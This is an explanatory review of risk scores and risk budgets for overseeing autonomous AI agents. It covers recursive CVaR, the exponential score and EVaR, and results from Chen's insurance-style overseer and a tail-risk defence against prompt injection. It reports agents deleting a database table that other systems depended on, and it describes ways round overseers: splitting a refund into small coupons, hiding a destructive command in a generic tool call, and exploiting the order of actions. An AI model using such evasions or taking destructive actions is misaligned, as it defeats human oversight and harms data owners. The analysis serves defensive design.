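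In a recursive score, the opponent acts again at every step. Planning against the opponent is a robust decision problem, in which the planner prepares for the worst probabilities in a given range. Coache and Jaimungal extend this interpretation to convex risk measures, where the opponent also incurs a penalty that depends on how it distorts the probabilities.

This reading is useful because an overseer's probabilities are guesses. The score of 0.48 is a ceiling on the plan's average downtime even if the overseer has underestimated the chance of a broken backup, or of a failed move, by a factor of up to ten. The ceiling doesn't cover failures that the overseer left out, because their probability is zero and the opponent can't raise it by multiplying by ten.

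Static CVaR also has an opponent, but its limit applies to the entire run, so it can make a complete course of events at most ten times as likely. The recursive opponent can make a broken backup ten times as likely and then a failed move ten times as likely, which multiplies the chance of both happening by 100. Over many steps, this can make the recursive score far too cautious.

### Passing a limit forward

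An overseer usually wants to keep risk within a limit rather than minimise it. Chow and Pavone study an agent that minimises an average loss, such as the time a job takes, while keeping the recursive score of another loss, such as downtime, within a limit.

The limit can't stay the same from step to step. Suppose it is 1 hour at the start of the database move. The upgrade scores 0.48, so it passes. But if the upgrade breaks the backup, the safest remaining action scores 2, and an overseer that still applied a limit of 1 would block both routes and leave the agent stuck.

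Chow and Pavone instead give each possible next situation its own limit. The loss at this step plus σ of the new limits must not exceed the current limit. If the limit for an intact backup is 0.1, the limit r for a broken one has to satisfy

(0.02 × r + 0.08 × 0.1)/0.1 ≤ 1,

so r can be as high as 4.6. After a broken backup, the overseer then allows the slow route, which scores 2, and blocks the fast route, which scores 10. By monotonicity, an agent that respects the new limit in each situation also respects the original one.

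The limit for each situation must be at least the lowest score that the agent can still achieve there. The agent then always has at least one permitted action, provided the original limit was achievable and the overseer's list of situations is complete. An agent in the middle of a migration needs this guarantee because stopping halfway can be harmful.

There are many ways to divide up a limit. Raising the limit for an intact backup to 0.5 lowers the highest possible limit for a broken one to 3. The planner picks the division with the lowest average cost, which requires working backwards twice. The first pass finds the lowest achievable score in every situation, and the second finds the lowest cost for every combination of situation and limit. Each step of the second pass requires solving a large optimisation problem that is not convex in general, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution.

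Chow and Pavone illustrate the result with a machine that an operator can maintain or leave alone. If the machine is working, a very tight limit is impossible to meet, a moderate one forces the operator to pay for maintenance, and a loose one lets the operator do nothing.

If the overseer has to enforce a limit on the risk, it again has to keep track of a number throughout the run, much as it does with the threshold of a static score. The recursive score removes this need only when the aim is to make the risk as low as possible.

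### Learning a recursive score from runs

The calculations so far assume known probabilities. A system that learns average losses can improve its estimate after every transition from one situation to the next, because single observations are correct on average. This method fails for a recursive CVaR. The CVaR of one observed value is that value, so a learner that applied CVaR to each observation and averaged the results would get the plain average.

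Tamar and colleagues dealt with this in 2015 by sampling from the opponent's probabilities. They used an actor-critic algorithm, in which one component, the critic, estimates the scores and another, the actor, adjusts the agent's behaviour. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to work out which transitions the opponent would make more likely. It then simulates a run with those distorted probabilities and draws several possible next situations at each step.

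Coache and Jaimungal replaced the critic and the actor with neural networks and extended the method to convex measures and behaviour that changes during a run. They also simulate many extra transitions from each situation the agent visits, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation. With 100 extra transitions at each of 1,000 steps, a run would require 100,000 simulated actions. An agent can repeat a command this way in copies of a sandbox, but not on a live server.

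Jiang and Powell observe that estimation errors also compound over time, because each new estimate builds on an imperfect estimate for the following step. This does not happen when estimating a static score. As learning progresses, they steer sampling towards the outcomes that matter for the tail, to make better use of each sample.

The threshold form of CVaR makes it possible to learn from single transitions. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe a learner that chooses a threshold along with each action, so one observed transition gives an estimate that is correct on average for that threshold.

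Their own proposal replaces CVaR with a measure that is easier to estimate. The learner draws a small batch of possible next situations and records the worst score among them. The average of this worst score over many batches is itself a coherent risk measure. For an action that does harm of size 2 with probability 5%, the average loss is 0.1, and the average worst loss in batches of two is 2 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.195, so even a batch of two nearly doubles the weight of the rare harm. However, the proven limit on the learner's total shortfall grows exponentially with the number of steps, and one of their two test problems has only eight steps.

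Two other papers cover actor-critic methods. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) avoids the distorted probabilities that made earlier methods complicated. Its algorithm can also learn off-policy, from runs produced by a different version of the agent, so a developer could use stored records. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) concerns financial hedging. Because few transitions fall into a small tail, its algorithm enlarges the actor's batches in inverse proportion to the tail fraction, so a tail fraction of 1% calls for batches 100 times as large.

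*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses recursive scores to train language models. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, making the response that people preferred more likely relative to the other. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is a step, and the current situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The risk it penalises is drift, the distance between the trained model's token probabilities and those of the model before this training.

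In AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of responses, the better risk-aware variant had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%. The two variants of a token-level method that uses only averages reached 53.0% and 52.2%, and the standard method reached 44.7%. On film reviews and assistant dialogues, the risk-aware models mostly drifted less, with similar or better accuracy.

This is weak evidence for an overseer. The models, GPT-2 Large and two versions of Pythia with up to 2.8 billion parameters, were small and old even in 2025, and drift from an earlier model is not the same as harm. The final training formula also computes a risk score for each token separately and adds up the scores, so the penalty does not keep the nesting used in the derivation. The proof of consistency depends on monotonicity, which Zhang and colleagues do not list among their conditions.

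### Choosing the measure to suit the plan

All of these methods start with a risk measure and look for a plan. In a November 2026 paper, Shapiro and Li instead start with a plan and construct risk measures under which it is time-consistent, meaning that it remains optimal at every later step. The plan can be almost anything, as long as no alternative is strictly better in every outcome.

For each alternative, they pick a set of outcomes in which the given plan does at least as well. Within that set, they apply an ordinary risk measure to the loss of the plan under review minus the loss of the given plan. The new score is the highest result over all alternatives. The given plan scores zero in every situation because it doesn't differ from itself. Each alternative scores at least zero because its own set contains only outcomes in which it does no better than the given plan. The given plan is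 therefore optimal at every step.

A server that is busy 99% of the time shows how permissive this is. A reckless plan moves the database immediately, which causes 10 hours of downtime if the server is busy and none if it is idle. A careful plan always causes 1 hour. The reckless plan averages 9.9 hours of downtime. But the construction compares the two plans only when the server is idle, and the reckless plan does better in that case, so it scores 0 and the careful plan scores 1. A plan that never caused any downtime would also score 0.

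Time consistency alone therefore rules out very little. A developer who chose the risk measure after seeing what the agent planned to do could call almost any behaviour consistent. The chosen behaviour always scores zero, so no positive limit would stop it. Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the given plan and are not law-invariant.

Shapiro and Li cite earlier proofs that, among coherent measures that are law-invariant at every step, only the average and the worst case give the same result whether an overseer applies them once to the whole run or recursively. For CVaR at any tail fraction between those two extremes, the static and recursive scores must differ on some plans. The result does not apply to the exponential score, because that score is not coherent.

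## The exponential score, which gives the same answer both ways

An overseer that can do without coherence has another option, a score whose static and recursive versions agree on every plan. This is the exponential score, which mathematicians call the entropic risk measure:

S = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)].

Here L is the loss of the run, E is the average, log is the natural logarithm, and γ is a positive number that sets the aversion to risk. Each extra unit of loss multiplies an outcome's weight by e^γ. The logarithm and the division by γ turn the result back into units of loss, so a guaranteed loss of 3 hours scores 3 hours. The score approaches the average loss as γ approaches zero, and the worst possible loss as γ grows without limit.

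### Why the two versions agree

Write Eₜ for the average given everything the overseer knows at step t, and Sₜ for the score at that step:

Sₜ = (1/γ) × log Eₜ[exp(γL)].

The proof needs only the law of iterated expectations: today's average of tomorrow's average is today's average. By definition, exp(γSₜ₊₁) equals Eₜ₊₁[exp(γL)]. Averaging both at step t gives

Eₜ[exp(γSₜ₊₁)] = Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[exp(γL)]] = Eₜ[exp(γL)].

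Taking logarithms and dividing by γ turns the left side into the exponential score of Sₜ₊₁ and the right side into Sₜ. Scoring the next step's score therefore gives the same number as scoring the final loss directly. *RASR* (2022) calls this the tower property. Each exponential cancels the logarithm from the step after it, so the adjustment for risk does not compound across steps.

Plan X, the database move that begins with a compatibility test, confirms this. With γ = 1, branch 1 scores 1 because its loss is certain. Branch 2, with its 5% chance of losing 2, scores log(0.95 + 0.05 × e²) = 0.277. The recursive score at the start is

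log(0.5 × e^1 + 0.5 × e^0.277) = 0.703,

and the static score, computed from the three possible final losses, is

log(0.475 + 0.5 × e^1 + 0.025 × e²) = 0.703.

Plan Y scores 1.1 throughout, so the overseer prefers plan X at the start and in both branches. At γ = 4 it would choose plan Y, because plan X then scores 1.16 at the start. It would regret that choice if the test failed, where plan X scores 1, but not if the test passed, where plan X scores 1.25. The overseer can't know before the test whether it will regret the choice, so its scores don't contradict each other.

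The agreement depends on keeping γ constant. Reinforcement learning often discounts later losses, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, which amounts to lowering γ as the run goes on. With a factor of 0.99, γ falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps, and later decisions become almost risk-neutral. An overseer has little reason to discount, since losing a database at step 1,000 is as bad as losing it at step 1.

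We can also see this result through the opponent who changes the odds. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that under the exponential score the opponent has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty for changing the odds. The penalty is the relative entropy divided by γ. Relative entropy is the average, under the distorted probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of distorted to true probability. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty for a whole run is the sum of the penalties for its steps. The opponent is penalized at the same rate at every step, whatever it did earlier. In plan X with γ = 1, it raises the chance of a failed test from 50% to 67% and the chance that the fast route goes wrong from 5% to 28%.

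### The only family with this property

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that no other kind of score can do this. Their theorem covers bounded losses and assumes the following:

- A run without losses scores zero, a higher loss never lowers the score, and a known loss adds exactly its own amount.
- The score at the start is law-invariant.
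- Scoring the score at any later step gives the score at the start.
- Any chance of a loss, however small, scores above zero.

A score that meets these conditions must be an exponential score for some γ, where γ = 0 gives the average and γ = ∞ gives the worst case. Negative values of γ also meet the conditions, but they reward risk, and requiring the score to be convex rules them out. Of these scores, only the average and the worst case are coherent, which is the earlier result that Shapiro and Li cite.

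*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) gives a related proof that shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose plan A scores lower than plan B, and a coin flip decides whether the agent carries out the chosen plan or an unrelated third plan. If the score is consistent and law-invariant, choosing A must still score lower than choosing B before the flip, whatever the third plan is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a continuous score with this independence property ranks plans by the average of some function of the loss. CVaR lacks the property, which is why the ranking of plans X and Y reverses.

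The function must also rank two plans the same way after a guaranteed loss is added to both. Squared loss fails this test. A certain loss of 3 hours has a square of 9, and a 10% chance of losing 10 hours has an average square of 10, so the certain loss looks better. If the run has already lost 20 hours, the average squares of the total loss are 529 and 450, so the gamble looks better. Only exponential and linear functions always preserve the ranking. With an exponential, adding 20 hours to every outcome multiplies both averages by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

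Kupper and Schachermayer also show that, without the rule that a known loss adds its own amount to the score, every continuous, strictly increasing function of the loss yields a consistent, law-invariant score. An overseer could then use squared losses, but it would have to keep track of the losses so far.

The theorem does not apply to recursive CVaR because recursive CVaR is not law-invariant. It gives plan X a score of 1, but gives 1.25 to a plan with the same three final losses and probabilities, all decided in a single step. The theorem also does not apply to static CVaR with a moving tail fraction, because it covers scores that depend, partway through a plan, only on what can still happen. The moving tail fraction in one branch also depends on how bad the other branches would have been.

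### What the exponential score costs

The choice of γ can decide the verdict. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 hours has an average loss of 0.01 hours, and its exponential score ranges from almost nothing to almost the full loss:

| γ (per hour) | Score (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 90.8 |

The rare disaster barely affects the score when γ times the loss is well below log(10,000), or about 9.2. The score rises steeply near that point, and well above it the score is roughly the loss minus 9.2/γ.

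The unit of loss matters for the same reason. If an overseer with γ = 0.01 starts measuring loss in minutes instead of hours and forgets to divide γ by 60, the score of this risk jumps from about 1 minute to 85 hours. *DP for dynamic risk measures* makes the same point with dollars and cents. A fixed unit solves this for one overseer, but two teams that measure harm differently can't share a value of γ.

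The exponential score also fails subadditivity, because losses that occur together can score far more than the sum of their separate scores. At γ = 0.1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 50 hours scores 0.15, but two such losses from the same cause score 11.6 together. The scores of independent losses add up exactly, which is convenient for an overseer that keeps a running total.

Some loss distributions have no finite exponential score. Suppose the chance of losing more than x hours is 1/x² for every x above 1. The average loss is 2 hours and the CVaR at a tail fraction of 1% is 20, but the exponential score is infinite for every positive γ, because the weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Capping the loss makes the score finite, but the cap then determines the score. At γ = 0.1, a cap of 1,000 hours gives a score of about 862, and a cap of 10,000 gives about 9,800. The CVaR rises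 only from 19.9 to 19.99 with the same change in cap.

Even small losses can cause this problem if a run has no fixed length. Suppose each step adds one minute of loss and the agent has a 99% chance of continuing after each step. The average loss per run is 100 minutes, but the exponential score is infinite once γ exceeds about 0.01 per minute.

Finally, the score does not refer to a tail fraction, and a database owner has no obvious way to judge a γ of 0.1 per hour. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) consider this difficulty and the dependence on units the two main obstacles to practical use.

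### Choosing γ from a tolerated loss

An owner who can name an intolerable loss and an acceptable probability for it can derive γ from them. The link is Chernoff's bound, which Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use for this purpose. In terms of the score S, the probability of losing at least T is at most

exp(−γ(T − S)).

Suppose the owner wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 hours, and the overseer will approve plans that score up to 10 hours. Then γ × 90 must be at least 9.2, so γ = 0.102 is enough. Every approved plan meets the owner's requirement if the probabilities are right. The bound is somewhat stricter than necessary. If a plan's only danger is a loss of 100 hours, the overseer approves it only when the chance of that loss is below about 1 in 15,600.

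A planner can also try every γ. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues prove that, in a problem with finitely many situations and actions, the best plan stays the same over ranges of γ, so a finite list of plans covers all values. In randomly generated problems, moving from one range to the next almost always changes a single action, in one situation at one step. Their algorithm computes the whole list, and the planner can then pick the plan with the lowest CVaR or the lowest chance of exceeding a threshold. A plan that also tracks the losses so far may have a lower CVaR than any on the list.

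### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, makes the choice of γ part of the score. For a tail fraction q,

EVaR = the minimum over γ of S + log(1/q)/γ.

The formula comes from Chernoff's bound. Setting T to S + log(1/q)/γ makes the bound equal q, and EVaR is the lowest such T across values of γ. In some cases this minimum is a limit that no finite γ reaches. EVaR has a tail fraction and is coherent, so changing the unit of loss only rescales it. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) places it between CVaR at the same tail fraction and the worst case.

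EVaR is a poor approximation of CVaR for rare disasters, although Su and colleagues describe it as a close one. At a tail fraction of 10%, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 hours has a CVaR of 0.1 hours and an EVaR of 31.8 hours. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues note that the approximation works best when tails are light and outcomes vary finely. Agent losses are close to the opposite, since most are zero and a few are enormous.

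EVaR also loses time consistency, because the best γ changes as the overseer learns more. We can compare plan X with a new plan Z, which always loses 1 hour if the compatibility test fails and 1.75 hours if it passes. The tail fraction is again 10%.

| EVaR | Plan X | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| After a failed test | 1 | 1 |
| After a passed test | 1.77 | 1.75 |

Plan X is at least as risky as plan Z after either test result, but less risky at the start. For plan X, the best γ is about 4 at the start and 2.5 after a passed test. After a failed test, the loss is certain and the minimum is reached only as γ goes to infinity.

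EVaR replaces the opponent's penalty with a limit of log(1/q) on the relative entropy over the whole run. How much the opponent can still distort the probabilities then depends on how much of the limit it has already used, but an overseer that recalculates EVaR midway gives it the full limit again. The overseer can avoid this by precommitting, as with the threshold of static CVaR. It picks γ once, at the start, and uses the ordinary exponential score from then on.

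Neither score covers a danger that the model gives zero probability, nor does CVaR. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points this out for EVaR.

### Which scores a planner can optimise exactly

Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 that ordinary dynamic programming finds the plan with the lowest exponential score. The planner uses the same recursion as for a recursive score, with the exponential score as the one-step measure.

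Marthe, Garivier and Vernade asked in 2023 which other scores of the total loss allow this. They let the planner store the full probability distribution of the remaining loss for each situation, instead of a single number. Even so, they proved that for runs of fixed length without discounting, the method is guaranteed to find the best plan only for the average, the exponential score, and scores that rank plans the same way. The proof covers continuous scores, including CVaR. VaR is not continuous in the required sense, but it fails too, because it violates independence.

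More detail about the future therefore doesn't help the planner, which needs to remember past losses instead. Bäuerle and Ott found that the losses so far are the only extra variable needed for CVaR, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves the same for static risk measures.

EVaR needs no such variable. *RASR* optimises it by dynamic programming on exponential scores, because the plan with the best EVaR is also the best plan under the exponential score for some γ. Su and colleagues extend this to runs of no fixed length that are sure to end. As long as the scores stay finite, the best rule depends only on the current situation and not on the number of steps taken. The main scores then compare as follows:

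| Score | Coherent | Law-invariant | Time-consistent | Best action depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Situation |
| Exponential | No | Yes | Yes | Situation |
| EVaR | Yes | Yes | No | Situation, with γ fixed at the start |
| Static CVaR | Yes | Yes | No | Situation and losses so far |
| Recursive CVaR | Yes | No | Yes | Situation |

Scoring a fixed plan is easier than finding the best one. An overseer that only watches can work backwards through the steps to compute an approximate loss distribution, then calculate any of these scores from it. For an approximation by N equally likely losses, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade prove an upper bound on the error in CVaR that is proportional to the square of the number of steps and inversely proportional to both N and the tail fraction. A 1% tail therefore needs ten times as many points as a 10% tail for the same error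 bound. In a test with 70 steps and N = 1,000, the error also grew quadratically with the number of steps.

All of these results assume the probabilities are known. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that is unsure which model of the world is right. The planner computes a plan's average loss under each possible model and applies a risk measure to the distribution of those averages. Among monotone, law-invariant measures, only the worst case and the best case allow dynamic programming over situations alone, unless a new model is drawn at every step, in which case the average does too. The exponential score does not allow it in either setting.

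Even the average is inconsistent when the model is fixed but unknown, because early steps carry information about later ones. In an example by Benyamine and colleagues, restated here for losses, a process incurs a loss of 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each step's loss counts half as much as the one before. The average total loss is 1.386, but one backward step of the usual recursion gives 1.347. The recursion uses a 50% chance of continuing every time, although a process that has already continued once probably has a higher chance of doing so again.

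The same difficulty arises when an agent may have misunderstood its task from the start. An overseer can restore the tower property by applying the exponential score to the final loss itself and updating its probabilities after every action. The "current situation" must then include everything the overseer has learned about the agent during the run.

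## Risk budgets that are spent as the agent acts

The scores so far require probabilities for everything the agent might still do. A risk budget replaces much of this with a running total. The overseer starts the run with a fixed allowance of risk and assigns each action a risk value. It subtracts that value from the allowance when it lets the action through, and it blocks any action whose value exceeds what is left.

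CVaR is subadditive, so if the overseer computed the CVaR of every action at the start of the run, the sum would be an upper bound on the CVaR of the whole run. But an overseer that assesses actions one at a time computes these values during the run, so subadditivity alone doesn't guarantee that bound.

### Charging each action against a safe default

The most detailed design comes from *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) by Hao-Hsuan Chen, who studies risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University. Chen treats every action as something to insure, but charges only for actions with outside effects that the agent can't freely undo. Reasoning and generating text are free.

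Chen compares each action with a safe default, a less committing action with the same purpose. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. A contract fixes the defaults before the run. Otherwise the agent's operator could pick whichever default made the charge smallest.

With ρ for a recursive score, the charge is

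ρ(loss if the agent takes the action) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default).

Both terms assume the same fixed rule for what the agent does afterwards. If the difference is negative, the charge is zero, so an agent can't add to its budget by reducing risk. Chen's standard choice for ρ is the exponential score, but any recursive score with convex one-step measures also works.

Suppose an agent wants to move a database by a route that has a 5% chance of causing 2 hours of downtime. The safe default is to wait for a person's approval, which always takes a quarter of an hour. With CVaR at a tail fraction of 10%, the route scores 1 and the default scores 0.25, so the charge is 0.75.

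Because the charge is a difference, the budget covers only the risk that an action adds. If an agent is halfway through a migration, stopping might lose 3 hours and continuing might lose 2. Continuing then uses none of the budget, so the agent can continue even if the budget is empty. This lets the agent get out of a bad situation, but the budget never reflects the 2 hours unless the overseer charged for them when the migration began.

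The overseer rarely knows an action's exact charge, so it allows the action only if an upper estimate of the charge fits within the remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate. Chen's budget theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the estimates in the run is too low. Then, with at least the same probability, the true charges of all permitted actions total no more than the initial budget, because each true charge is at most its deduction and the deductions can't exceed the budget.

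The difficulty is all in meeting the assumption. Chen suggests obtaining the estimates by conformal prediction, which adds a safety margin based on the errors of past predictions. The basic method works if new cases are statistically interchangeable with old ones. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to the charges generally breaks this condition, and Chen leaves the problem to methods that keep adjusting during use.

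Chen also explicitly does not claim that charging for risk makes an agent safer. The agent's reward may push it towards worse outcomes elsewhere, or there may be no safer way to do the task, in which case the agent stops. The theorem limits the sum of the charges, which is not the same as the loss.

### From charges to losses

The budget limits a risk score of the whole run if each action's loss is known by the next step, losses add up, safe defaults cause no loss, and every charge assumes the agent will take only safe defaults afterwards. Chen does not prove this. Under these conditions, the charge for an action is the one-step score of that action's own loss.

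For the last action, this score is at most the remaining budget, because otherwise the overseer would have blocked the action. If the action before it is charged c against a remaining budget of B, it leaves B − c, so the later losses score at most B − c whatever happens next. Adding this known amount to the action's own score of c gives at most B. The same argument applies to each earlier action, so the recursive score of the run is at most the initial budget.

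This limits the recursive score. With the exponential score, it also limits the static score, because the two agree, but with CVaR it does not.

If the overseer scores each action on the assumption that the agent will carry out the rest of its plan, it can deduct the same danger from the risk budget twice, once when the plan begins and again at the dangerous step.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, takes another route from charges to losses. The overseer sets aside a reserve for each action, and αₛ is the largest acceptable chance that action s adds a loss above its reserve, given everything that has happened so far. These error probabilities have to add up to no more than a fixed total, α. The total added loss can exceed the total reserve only if at least one action exceeds its own reserve. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule known as the union bound.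 Therefore,

P(total added loss > budget) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ ≤ α.

The actions don't have to be independent, which is an advantage for agents because their mistakes often share a cause. The drawback is that each action is allowed only a very small error probability. Chen divides the total error probability, α, equally among the actions, so a total of 5% over 1,000 actions leaves 0.005% for each, or 1 in 20,000.

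This is a limit on the run's VaR, and it has the usual weakness of VaR. An action with a 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying a company's records satisfies the condition with a reserve of zero, because the loss exceeds the reserve no more often than the rule allows. If the agent takes 1,000 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one destroys the records is 4.9%, yet the actions use none of the budget.

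### Charges that add up to the same total

A risk budget is of little use if an agent can avoid charges by taking smaller steps. Chen's *Foundations* paper addresses this by charging for cumulative exposure, a running total of what is at stake, such as dollars refunded. The total covers everything inside a boundary that the contract defines, for example one company's refunds in one currency over the past month.

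Let E be the exposure so far, e the exposure that the next action adds, and Φ a function that never decreases and is zero at zero. The charge for the action is

Φ(E + e) − Φ(E).

When the charges for several actions are added, the middle terms cancel. If one action adds e and the next adds f, the charges are Φ(E + e) − Φ(E) and Φ(E + e + f) − Φ(E + e). They add up to Φ(E + e + f) − Φ(E), which is also the charge for one action that adds e + f. Inside one boundary, the total charge therefore depends only on the exposure at the beginning and at the end, a result Chen calls the no-splitting theorem.

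Chen tested what happens without such pooling. In one simulated case, an agent with a risk budget of 500 tries to refund a customer $500. The refund requires a reserve of 675, so the overseer blocks it. But the rules treat small payments as pre-approved, so the agent can give away the same $500 in ten $50 coupons without using any of its budget.

The repaired version pools the payments and uses

Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50)⁺,

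so only the exposure above $50 carries a charge. The refund costs 1.5 × 450 = 675. The first coupon is free and the other nine cost 75 each, which also makes 675.

Pooling makes the totals equal, but it does not block the first coupon. The first seven coupons use 450 of a risk budget of 500, so the agent gives away $350 before the overseer blocks the eighth. Chen adds preauthorization, under which the overseer scores the risk of the entire bundle before it allows any part of it. This requires the overseer to know that the ten coupons belong together, so an agent that decided on each coupon as it went along would still get seven through.

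The cancellation is algebraic and works for any Φ, but the charges reflect the actual risk only if two assumptions hold. First, the overseer must be able to observe and update the exposure before setting the charge for the next action. Second, the risk must depend on past actions only through the total exposure, apart from facts outside the boundary that splitting can't reset.

The second assumption often fails for software agents because the order of actions matters. Upgrading a server and then deleting its old backup is much safer than deleting the backup first. But if each action adds a fixed amount of exposure, both orders use the same amount of the risk budget. Chen acknowledges that an agent can exploit the order of actions when the assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't cover actions that an operator spreads over several accounts or sessions.

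The overseer must also recognise what an action does. In another of Chen's tests, the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general tool for database commands. The first version of the overseer treated this as an ordinary outside message and reserved 230 instead of 1,000, so it allowed the command on a budget of 500. The repaired version checks the command inside the message before deciding how much to reserve. Chen notes that the repair covers only the command patterns in the test.

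### What happened on a real database

In Chen's working version, the agent never holds the credentials for the database or the payment system. It submits each proposed action to the overseer, which translates the proposal into a standard form and calculates how much of the risk budget to reserve for it. If enough budget remains, the overseer deducts the reserve and issues a single-use permit for exactly that action. The permit becomes invalid if the relevant data change before the agent uses it. Two agents that share a budget can't both use the same part of it, because the overseer checks the budget and deducts the reserve in one operation. The overseer does not return the reserve to the budget if the action turns out to be harmless.

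Chen recorded 360 runs in which agents built on three language models worked on database tasks without restrictions. The overseer then processed the same proposals under different budgets, so any difference came from the budget rather than chance variation in the agents' behaviour.

| Budget | Runs with a destructive action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 0% | $0 |
| 5,750 | 0% | $153 |
| 6,250 | 0% | $227 |
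| 6,500 | 53.3% | $947 |
| 8,000 | 53.3% | $948 |

The average loss jumps between budgets of 6,250 and 6,500 because deleting a table requires a reserve of roughly 6,400, which only the larger budget can cover. At 6,500, the loss rises to almost nine tenths of what it was with no overseer.

The budget in this experiment therefore mostly determines whether a single kind of action is allowed. The guarantee is also loose. A typical destructive action did about $1,350 of damage, around a fifth of its reserve, and the average loss at a budget of 6,500 was about a seventh of the budget. An owner who chose 6,500 because a loss of that size was tolerable would have allowed nearly all the damage the agents would have done without a budget.

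A budget that suits one kind of work also does not carry over to another. Chen weighted each action by how much authority it requires, then found the budget that would let half of the weighted work through. That budget was 289 in a refund simulator and 6,457 on the database, a 22-fold difference.

Chen also ran a small live panel, in which the agents could respond to the overseer's decisions. Three models, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, each attempted two database tasks five times under several settings. In one task, a table looked unused but other systems depended on it. With a budget of 500, the overseer prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. This result was guaranteed because the harmful actions far exceeded that budget. An overseer that blocked everything would have done equally well.

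With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five attempts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. Its other three runs ended without harm because the model never proposed the deletion, although the budget would have covered it. After a first refusal, the models made between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals on average, and the model that made the most on one task made the fewest on the other. Five attempts per setting are too few to rank the models, but they show that the same budget can lead to different losses with different agents.

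### When the operator wants to pay less

So far, the overseer has had to deal only with the agent. A third paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), considers an operator who may choose or misreport the model to reduce the charges.

An operator can use less of the risk budget by choosing an unreliable model. If a model writes its commands in an invalid format, the overseer can't score their risk and nothing happens, so the model looks perfectly safe. In a run of Chen's experiments, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands about 36% of the time. If invalid commands don't use any of the budget, an operator may prefer such a model to one that works.

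Chen illustrates this with a successful action worth $1,350 to the operator and a failed one that costs $500. The average charge in the experiments was about $7,131, so a working model loses about $5,780 per action, while a model that always fails loses only $500. A fee of about $5,280 for each invalid command would remove the advantage of failing. But the charges themselves are also a problem, because at such prices an operator would do better not to run the agent at all.

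An operator might also declare a reliable model and run a worse one. If this saves $200 in charges and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $200/0.3, or about $667, to remove the expected gain. If the insurer can never detect the switch, no penalty is large enough. Chen stresses that closing such loopholes protects the contract but does not make the agent safe, because the contract may still cover an agent that an attacker has taken over.

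### Checking the next step's tail against what is left

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on attackers. Its overseer gives each step a cost and keeps one budget for the whole run. It estimates the tail of the next step's cost and compares that estimate with the remaining budget. It then deducts only the cost that the step actually incurs, whereas Chen's overseer deducts an action's estimated risk before the action happens.

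For the estimate, the overseer samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and calculates a cost for each. It then takes a weighted average of the 11 highest costs, with more weight on the higher ones. This is a spectral risk measure, a generalisation of CVaR that allows unequal weights within the tail. In symbols, the check is

M(cost of the next step) ≤ B − C,

where M is the spectral score, B the initial budget and C the cost so far. If the action fails the check, the overseer rejects it and asks the agent for another. After several failed attempts, it ends the run with a fixed safe response.

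The amount of the risk budget that a step uses depends on a formula and on a language model that rates how risky the step looks. The formula starts with 0.5 for low risk and 12 for critical risk. It then multiplies this value by factors that depend on what the action does, such as 0.8 for reading and 2.2 for an irreversible action, with further increases for outside recipients and personal data. A critical, irreversible action would use at least 26.4 under the formula, which is more than the full budget of 20, so the overseer would reject it even at the start of a run.

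Pan and colleagues tested the method against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to the agent. In a direct injection, the instructions are in the user's request, and in an indirect one, they are in material the agent reads while working. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models. It also shows the results when the researchers removed one part of the method at a time.

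| Version | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Best competing defence | 63.9% | 46.0% |
| Full method | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Without the model of how steps affect each other | 57.2% | 37.8% |
| Without the unequal weights | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Average cost instead of the tail | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No shared budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

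The full method did best by a clear margin. When no one attacked them, agents using it completed about as many tasks as agents without a defence (63.6% compared with 61.8%). It took 2.34 times as much computation. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to 3.9%.

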